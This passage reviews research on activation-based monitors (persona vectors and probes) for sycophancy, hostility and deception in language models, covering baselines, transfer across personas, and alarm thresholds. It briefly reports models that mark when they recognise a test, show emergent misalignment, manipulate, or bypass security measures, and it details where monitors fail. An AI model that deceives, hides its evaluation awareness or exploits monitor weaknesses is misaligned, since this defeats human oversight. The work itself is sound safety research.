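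Conversations still differ from one another after the instruction is removed, and *Gotta Catch them all* shows that a trait's effect can look small beside those differences. The study placed Gemma-2 in 948 situations with some social pressure to agree. It ran each situation with a neutral system prompt and with one prompt for each of three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict.

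Activations had a cosine of about 0.99 when the persona changed and the situation stayed the same, and nearly the same cosine when the situation changed and the persona stayed the same. For vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.99 means that the distance between them is about 14 per cent of their length. Both changes therefore had similarly small effects compared with a large component common to all the prompts. The paper concludes that the situation dominates the activations, but the similar cosines don't show that. Topic differences as large as those between whole personas are still a problem for a monitor, because they could easily hide a mild trait.

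To isolate the persona's effect, the study subtracted the activation for the neutral prompt in the same situation:

deviation = (activation with the persona) − (activation with the neutral prompt)

The deviations fell into perfectly separate groups at layer 18, even though a judge model that read only the replies identified the mode just 57.8 per cent of the time. Only the system prompt differed within each situation, so the subtraction leaves the effect of that prompt. The perfect separation may therefore show only that the activations reflect which prompt the model received.

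The researchers therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations meant to bring out each mode. Probes identified the mode with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18. This is better evidence about uninstructed sycophancy, although the probes may have detected the kind of pressure in the situation rather than the mode itself. Probes trained on the personas transferred poorly to these situations until the researchers removed a constant offset that the persona prompts had added, after which they reached 81.7 per cent accuracy at layer 22. The instructed and uninstructed versions seem to overlap only partly.

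Subtracting a baseline can make a trait much easier to detect. Suppose a trait raises the projection by 1 unit, differences in topic add variation with a standard deviation of 3, and everything else adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the readings are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.59. Subtracting a baseline that removes the topic's contribution without adding noise raises the AUROC to 0.92.

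A live monitor usually has no such baseline, because each conversation runs only once. Running the same message again with a neutral system prompt doesn't help when the trait is unprompted, because the original system prompt was already neutral and the difference between the two pre-response readings would be zero. The operator could instead add an instruction to be candid, but the difference would then include the effect of that instruction. Rewriting the user's message to remove the pressure would give a better baseline, but it takes an extra model call and may also change the topic.

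An operator can still remove some of the variation between subjects such as coding and medicine by subtracting the average reading on ordinary questions in each subject, or the average over the current deployment's traffic. Subtracting either average would not remove the differences between two medical questions.

Kumar's experiments also suggest that the largest differences between activations often have little to do with the trait. A probe for deception that used only the direction of greatest variation had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, depending on the model. With the five directions of greatest variation, it had 0.91 to 0.99. A linear probe on the full activations scored at least 0.998 on the same data, and it also produces a single direction. This counts against Kumar's conclusion that no single direction represents deception. The results do show that the linear probe's direction is not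 the one along which the activations vary most.

### The same trait under another persona

Researchers usually extract trait directions while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, repeats the extraction with the model prompted to play other personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed substantially with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also went with differences in how well probes worked and what effect steering had. According to the paper, monitors may become less accurate as the model moves away from the default assistant.

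That is a serious problem for detecting hostility, because a hostile model has probably left its usual character. The problem could also arise without a request for role-play, since Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the assistant character in emotional conversations. But the personas in the conference paper were created with prompts, and gradual drift may change the trait directions less than prompting does.

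*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme change. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After a user announced "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe began to score false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day conversations included.

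They then tested this more robust probe on role-play conversations, including one in which the model talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each turn, they compared the probe's readings for true and false answers to a set of questions. True answers to general science questions continued to get higher readings than false ones, but the order reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation. This reversal also occurred when the model processed a conversation written by another model, though the effect was much weaker when the text was clearly framed as a science-fiction story.

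An operator who tested this probe with general science questions halfway through such a conversation would wrongly conclude that it still worked. A monitor for hallucination would be especially vulnerable, because a model that has taken on a deluded character might produce falsehoods that the probe classifies as factual. But the probe measures factuality, and these conversations are unusual, so the result doesn't show how often a sycophancy or hostility direction would reverse.

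A character a model plays may also differ from one it acquired in training. The LessWrong forum post *When role playing do models believe what they say* reports that models with emergent misalignment defended false claims far more than aligned models did, in all three model families it tested. In one example, a misaligned model called Pol Pot's evacuation of cities a reasonable logistical decision, and repeated the claim when the user asked if it was sure. The misaligned models stood by their misaligned claims about half the time, and fine-tuning had also changed how they represented truth on a broad range of subjects. A direction extracted while an aligned model plays a villain might therefore fit a misaligned model poorly.

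As a precaution, an operator could extract the direction under several personas and check how much the readings differ. If they differ widely on a conversation, the operator has a reason to send that conversation to a judge model instead of relying on the projection.

### Subtracted averages and fitted directions

Even with suitable examples, subtracting averages doesn't generally give the best predictor. Suppose activations with and without the trait are normally distributed around averages μ₁ and μ₀, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how the entries vary together. The best linear direction is then

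w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The subtracted direction is only the part in brackets. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons.

For example, suppose a trait shifts two coordinates by 1 unit each. The first has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second, which also varies with the topic, has a standard deviation of 3. The subtracted direction, (1, 1), weights both equally and has an AUROC of 0.68. The best direction, (4, 0.11), gives the second coordinate almost no weight and has an AUROC of 0.92. But Σ has millions of entries in a real model, so estimating it from a few hundred answers is unreliable, and a fitted direction can easily reflect chance patterns in its training data.

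Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, compared the two approaches on another behaviour. Their model had learned to add a marker symbol to its answer when it recognised that it was being tested. They tried to predict the marker from activations just before the model began its reasoning. They built four directions from the difference between average activations on prompts that described a test and prompts that described ordinary use. These directions had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, close to chance. They trained six other probes on the original model's reasoning, which a judge model had labelled for whether it recognised a test. The best of the six had a median AUROC of 0.661 and the worst 0.477.

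The best trained probe is a difference between two averages, just like the four contrastive directions, but its examples come from reasoning in which the model recognised a test by itself. Its better result is therefore stronger evidence about where the examples should come from than about whether subtraction works. If the same holds for sycophancy or hostility, researchers should build the direction from unprompted examples, even if they keep subtracting averages.

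The advantage also varied across benchmarks. The best probe had AUROCs of 0.794 and 0.850 on two benchmarks, but 0.512 and 0.527 on the other two, indistinguishable from chance. On the benchmark where it scored 0.850, the first word of the prompt predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973, so neither method's score there is very informative. The contrastive directions all scored below chance on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations.

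Li and colleagues' fitted direction beat the subtracted one on misaligned models, but it too came from different data. Kumar's results also suggest that varied examples help. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a deception probe did no better than chance when the answers imitated styles such as pirate speech or sarcasm. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. This shows that varied training data can help a probe work across styles, but the lies were still instructed, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety also helps a probe detect uninstructed lies.

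### Persona axes that transfer between datasets

The best evidence for building detectors from instructed personas comes from Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* They suspected that ordinary probes fail on new datasets because they learn quirks of their training data, so they let their probe use only differences between personas.

For deception, the researchers had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker. For sycophancy, they used five sycophantic personas, including a flatterer and a yes-man, and five others, including a critic and a sceptic. Each persona had two versions of its instructions, and all the personas on an axis answered the same 10 or 12 questions. The researchers averaged the layer 14 activations over each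 persona's answers and subtracted the average over all the personas. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

The first component cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones, and the default assistant was close to the harmless group. The researchers tested this component on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets without further training. It did better than chance overall, and so did a direction computed by subtracting one group's average from the other's. The researchers also projected each answer's activations onto the first three components and trained a probe on those three numbers.

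For most pairs of different training and test datasets, this probe had a higher AUROC than one trained on the full activations. The largest gains came where the full-activation probe had transferred worst. Performance sometimes fell when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, possibly because the three components leave out quirks that help only on that dataset. An axis built from both sets of personas also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

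This is more encouraging than the results on instructed lies, because several of the datasets don't simply ask for the behaviour. Three of the sycophancy datasets come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy that covers validating users, answering indirectly and accepting users' framing of a problem. Directions built from instructed flattery seem to capture at least part of this social sycophancy.

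The five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. The persona components narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The clusters are consistent with the poor transfer between factual and opinion sycophancy that Baez and colleagues found in Llama.

The sycophancy test sets were small, with 22 to 40 answers each. An AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08 with 40 answers and 0.11 with 22, so individual gains are unreliable even if the overall pattern is real. The researchers compared their components with the main components of each dataset and with a single random direction, which is a weak control for a probe that uses three components. They also repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but treat the results as secondary because the persona answers used to build the axis came from the smaller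 model.

All these readings average over the complete answer, so the experiment tests detection rather than prediction before the response. Testing prediction would require projecting the activations at the last prompt token onto the same components. This would be easy to try, and the ELEPHANT questions would be a reasonable place to start.

### Finding unprompted examples to test on

Any such test needs answers in which the model shows the trait by itself. An audit of 53 traits by Zeng and colleagues gives some idea of which traits models show this way. They asked Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b questions designed to bring out each trait, scored the answers from 0 to 100, and repeated this with increasingly strong steering.

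A trait counted as natural if it averaged at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from the strongest steering. It counted as steerable if it averaged less than 70 and gained at least 10 points. The remaining traits counted as intractable, because steering had little effect or the method couldn't produce a direction. The table gives the number of traits in each category.

| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B natural | Qwen3-8B steerable | Qwen3-8B intractable | gpt-oss-20b natural | gpt-oss-20b steerable | gpt-oss-20b intractable |
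|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to patients | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General style and personality | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Teaching young children | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil" because of the refusals described earlier. Developers want most of the natural traits, such as empathy, patience and resourcefulness. Sycophancy and hallucination were steerable in both models. Steering raised hallucination by an average of 39 points in Qwen3-8B and sycophancy by 33 points in gpt-oss-20b. In the patient conversations, a psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked ten traits as undesirable, including excessive validation and premature reassurance, and all ten were steerable.

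The cutoff of 70 applies to an average, so a model may show a steerable trait even without steering. If 40 per cent of a model's answers scored 90 for sycophancy and the rest scored 10, the average would be 42 and sycophancy would count as steerable, but the model would still provide plenty of unprompted examples. Sycophancy would also count as steerable in a model that scored 42 on every answer, though that model would provide no clear examples. Researchers looking for test examples therefore need the individual scores.

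Zeng and colleagues suggest a screen that takes little compute and could supply these scores. It runs 20 to 40 questions without steering and uses the average score to predict the trait's category. It agreed with the full procedure on 92.5 per cent of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5 per cent in gpt-oss-20b, partly because both methods use the unsteered average. For a monitoring test, the useful output would be the list of high-scoring answers. Because gpt-oss-20b was the judge, it would be safer to have a different model or a person check its own answers.

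The questions already encourage some of the traits. One is a request for the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy, and another begins "Don't you think social media has made our society more shallow". These are good sources of hallucination and sycophancy that the user invites, but the results may not carry over to neutral questions.

Ordinary questions would be more realistic but would produce far fewer examples of the trait. If a model flatters in 2 per cent of its answers, 1,000 answers contain about 20 examples. A measured AUROC of 0.75 would then have a standard error of about 0.06 and a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.63 to 0.87, which is too wide to distinguish a weak monitor from a fairly good one.

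Hostility is even harder to predict. When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b with the "evil" direction from its fine-tuned variant, the average evil score rose to as much as 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, so the answers must have varied widely. In some cases the model began to reason towards harmful content, then identified it as harmful and refused. Steering had raised the projection onto this direction in every case, so a high projection doesn't guarantee a hostile answer. Steering also can't provide unprompted examples of hostility, so researchers will probably have to keep using models with emergent misalignment to get them.

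However researchers collect the answers, they should choose them by trait score or at random, never by projection. If they inspect only the answers with the highest projections, they will find the monitor's false alarms but not the flattery it missed.

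## From a correlation to a usable warning

To turn a reading into an alarm, an operator needs to set a threshold. When a response's reading is above the threshold, the system holds the response back or sends it to a judge model. The threshold determines the hit rate (the share of responses with the trait that the alarm catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of responses without the trait that it flags). How often an alarm is right depends on these two rates and on the base rate, which is how common the trait is in ordinary use.

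### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 responses are hostile, and a detector flags 80 per cent of the hostile responses and 5 per cent of the rest. It raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14 per cent of its alarms are correct. If 20 per cent of the responses are sycophantic, a sycophancy detector with the same two rates raises 1,600 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 80 per cent are correct.

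The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds that an alarm is right = odds of the trait × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

In both cases, an alarm multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 0.80/0.05 = 16. For hostility, this raises the odds from 1 in 100 cases, or 1 to 99, to 16 to 99, so about 14 per cent of alarms are right. When the odds start at 1 to 4, they rise to 16 to 4, and 80 per cent of alarms are right. For hostility alarms to be right that often, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

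Sycophancy may therefore be easier to monitor than hostility, even if activations reveal both equally well. A base rate of 1 per cent is also high for hostility. Even after fine-tuning on harmful data, Kwon and colleagues' smaller model gave misaligned answers only 1.2 per cent of the time under an empty system prompt. If one answer in 10,000 were hostile, only about one alarm in 600 would be right.

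Most of the published correlations are too weak to produce an alarm with an 80 per cent hit rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Suppose the reading and the trait score are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the responses with the highest scores count as having the trait, and a second alarm flags the top 5 per cent of readings. The table compares the two alarms over 10,000 responses.

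| Alarm | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% hit rate, 5% false-alarm rate | 1% | 80 | 495 | 20 | 14% |
| 80% hit rate, 5% false-alarm rate | 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1% | 36 | 464 | 64 | 7% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 20% | 290 | 210 | 1,710 | 58% |

The correlation would have to be about 0.8 to match the first alarm at a base rate of 1 per cent. It would also have to hold across individual answers in the operator's own traffic, so a pooled correlation of 0.8 over graded system prompts would not be enough.

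### Choosing a threshold

Two readings with the same AUROC can perform very differently as alarms. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured this for whole models rather than single responses. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless data, and took readings from checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its scored answers were misaligned.

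They projected each checkpoint's activations onto directions for seven traits, including harmlessness, honesty and power-seeking, and trained a monitor to predict the misalignment rate from the changes in those projections. They compared it with a monitor that used only an "evil" persona vector. They tested both on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from datasets the monitors had not seen.

| Reading | Method | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
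|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil persona vector | Linear | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main axis of change in the seven traits | Random forest | 0.939 | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| All seven traits | Linear | 0.936 | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| All seven traits | Random forest | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The persona vector and the main axis have the same AUROC, but one alarm rarely misses a dangerous checkpoint and the other rarely flags a safe one. With linear regression, the seven traits did no better than the persona vector. They did better only with a more flexible method, such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

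Nearly half of these checkpoints were dangerous. If only 1 per cent were, about 4 per cent of the persona vector's alarms would be correct, compared with about 33 per cent of the best monitor's.

To calibrate an alarm for single responses, an operator can collect readings from normal traffic and have people or a judge model label a sample. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the readings from responses without the trait gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Low rates require a lot of labelled data, because at a rate of 0.2 per cent, 1,000 trait-free responses would contain only about two false alarms, far too few to place the threshold accurately.

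### Why a threshold may not carry over

A threshold that suits average traffic can fail on a particular topic. Suppose readings on trait-free answers are normally distributed and the threshold flags 5 per cent of them. If medical questions raise the reading by one standard deviation without changing the trait, the same threshold will flag 26 per cent of trait-free medical answers. A shift of this size is plausible, since topic explained more than half of the variance in the readings in *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*.

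The scale of the readings also differs between models. Typical activation length varied about 80-fold across Nghiem and colleagues' four models, so they divided the changes in the projections by that length. Some thresholds still did not transfer between models. A random-forest monitor fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and it missed 16.4 per cent after they refitted it on data from that model. Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, needed less adjustment.

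Changing the training method caused a similar problem. The monitors were calibrated on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On models whose weights had all been fine-tuned, the monitors still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but they missed about 22 per cent of the dangerous ones because the old threshold was wrong for these models.

A new layer also needs a new threshold, because the trait direction and the size of the activations can both differ between layers. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make probes portable across models by describing each activation relative to a set of anchors instead of by its raw values. An operator would still have to check the false-alarm rate on the new model's traffic.

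### What the reading adds to the text

Users of closed models can't see the activations at all, so they have to monitor the text. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a detector of this kind for coding agents, which can forget a user's instructions or invent earlier agreements over a long session. The detector compares each user message with 25 sentences that describe good working habits and 35 that describe mistakes, such as putting a secret key directly into a file. It averages the message's similarity to the three closest sentences in each set, and subtracts:

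drift score = (similarity to good habits) − (similarity to mistakes)

When the score is low, the system adds a warning to the model's context. The detector uses only the user's message, so it is an alternative to a reading taken before the response, not to one taken from the answer.

Wang tested the detector on 100 messages, half of which represented mistakes. The AUROC was 0.51 when the comparison sentences were abstract maxims, and 0.79 after Wang rewrote them as first-person descriptions of tasks. Switching to a different text-embedding model raised it to 0.84. Adding ten sentences based on test messages that the detector had misclassified raised it to 0.92, so the 0.92 is inflated. Wang also claims 0.83 on messages from real coding sessions in the paper's abstract, but writes in the section on that test that the results are still to come. Simple keyword matching scored 0.62.

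Real sessions also contained automatic system messages, and filtering these out removed an estimated 80 per cent of the false alarms. An operator should therefore calibrate on real traffic rather than on test prompts.

The warnings did little to change behaviour. Wang gave six models 20 risky messages each, with and without the warning, and a seventh model scored the answers for safety. The average score rose from 0.830 to 0.840, which could easily be chance. Resistance to inventing earlier agreements rose from 0.800 to 0.871. This increase was statistically significant on its own, but would not be after a standard correction for testing four behaviours.

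*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports mixed results from direct comparisons between probes and text monitors. Probes matched or beat text monitors at tasks such as predicting unsafe answers from partial reasoning, but access to a model's internals did not help an automated auditing agent. For sycophancy, the probes in *Sycophantic Anchors* clearly beat a text classifier in only one of four models. For an operator, the benefit of a probe is the number of extra cases a text classifier catches when it also has the activation reading, at the same false-alarm rate.

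A reading may save money even if it adds no accuracy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes often detect problems earlier and with less computation than text classifiers, because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. An operator could therefore use the reading to choose which responses a judge model checks. In the hostility example, the judge would check 575 responses instead of 10,000. If it confirmed 90 per cent of the true alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, 72 true alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so 74 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. The judge would do less well if the same features, such as an angry tone in a justified refusal, caused errors in both its verdicts and the reading.

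### Showing the readings to users

Anthropic suggests that the readings could also help users, since a highly active sycophancy vector may mean that the model isn't giving them a straight answer. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a display of such readings with 246 people in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. The display showed readings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness, taken at the end of the user's message.

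Each participant first had a ten-minute conversation without a display. In a second conversation, 81 people again had no display, 85 saw a static chart computed from the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message and marked the largest changes. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on each trait. The researchers measured the error as the typical difference between these ratings and the average readings over the conversation.

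People who saw either display had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than the control group's. If the errors are normally distributed, the average person with a display did better than about 64 per cent of the control group. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the updating display than with the static one (p = 0.037). The benefit came mostly from conversations with a chatbot given a more changeable, role-playing character.

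But the trial, like *Neural Transparency*, used the readings as the correct answers, so it shows only that people who saw the readings agreed with them more. One participant asked for advice on making friends, ignored the display and rated the chatbot as fully empathetic because its replies seemed kind. The study counted that rating as a large error because the empathy reading was negative throughout, but the reading may have been wrong.

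Karny and colleagues checked the readings against trait levels written into system prompts, and the levels explained at least 90 per cent of the variance. This shows only that the readings respond to instructions. In simulated conversations, messages designed to make the assistant sycophantic raised its sycophancy reading by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.66 for empathy. The display may therefore have given users little warning when their own messages made the assistant sycophantic.

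### Null tests and calibrated scorers

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, criticises the methods that use activations to detect drift during fine-tuning, including persona vectors and Nghiem and colleagues' monitor. According to Kaplan, none of the studies behind these methods reports a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model to see how much apparent drift is noise. Kaplan also says that none reports how behaviour changes as the dose of harmful data increases, or uses a calibrated scorer, meaning a judge whose errors the researchers have measured.

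Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was harmful, and took readings with Nghiem and colleagues' published code. The power-seeking reading rose steadily with the harmful share. But fine-tuning on only correct advice moved the reading about twice as far as harmful answers then moved it, and the model's answers did not become more self-interested. Kaplan concludes that the readings are sensitive but not specific. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed also changed some readings by about 20 per cent of the full effect of the harmful data.

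However, some of the movement after fine-tuning on correct advice may reflect a real loss of safety. When Kaplan tested the models without reasoning, the one fine-tuned on correct advice had a refusal rate for harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the original's.

Nobody appears to have published a reply, but Nghiem and colleagues' paper had already addressed part of the criticism. A second judge model agreed with the first on whether each of the 36 test runs was dangerous or safe, although this doesn't show that either model agrees with people. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless data moved the readings substantially, but the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.9 per cent of the safe checkpoints. A combination of seven readings can therefore be more specific than the single readings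 Kaplan examined.

Kaplan's most important result for a warning is that reasoning before answering can prevent the behaviour that a reading predicts. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the power-seeking reading had moved 71 per cent of the way to its value for fully harmful data. Without reasoning, the model gave 30 percentage points fewer aligned answers on self-interest than the model trained on correct advice. With reasoning, the difference was about 1 point, within the noise. A reading taken before the reasoning would therefore have raised a false alarm. An operator has to calibrate the alarm with the reasoning setting that the deployed model uses.

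These experiments compare models. A null test for single responses would have to compare paraphrases of a prompt, because running the same prompt twice gives the same pre-response reading. To test whether the reading predicts anything, researchers could shuffle the labels, as Aamir and Bin Adil did for capitulation.

### Reported use by developers

Anthropic has used related readings to study its own models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts with feature activations at the 99th percentile. The pipeline found cases of strategic manipulation and of the model bypassing security measures. A percentile threshold flags roughly the same amount of material however often the model misbehaves, so it helps reviewers decide what to read first but doesn't estimate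 how common misbehaviour is.

*Section 5* of the digest reports that, as part of an assessment of the model's welfare, Anthropic used emotion probes to track the model's internal states, including during deployment, and used persona vectors in its investigations. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that Anthropic experimented with interpretability methods when it assessed the model's alignment.

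Trained probes are closer to practical use than persona vectors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes safety monitoring as a common use of probes in production. But those probes are mostly used to detect misuse or other harmful content, which is more clearly defined than flattery. No developer appears to have published hit and false-alarm rates for a persona-vector alarm on ordinary answers.
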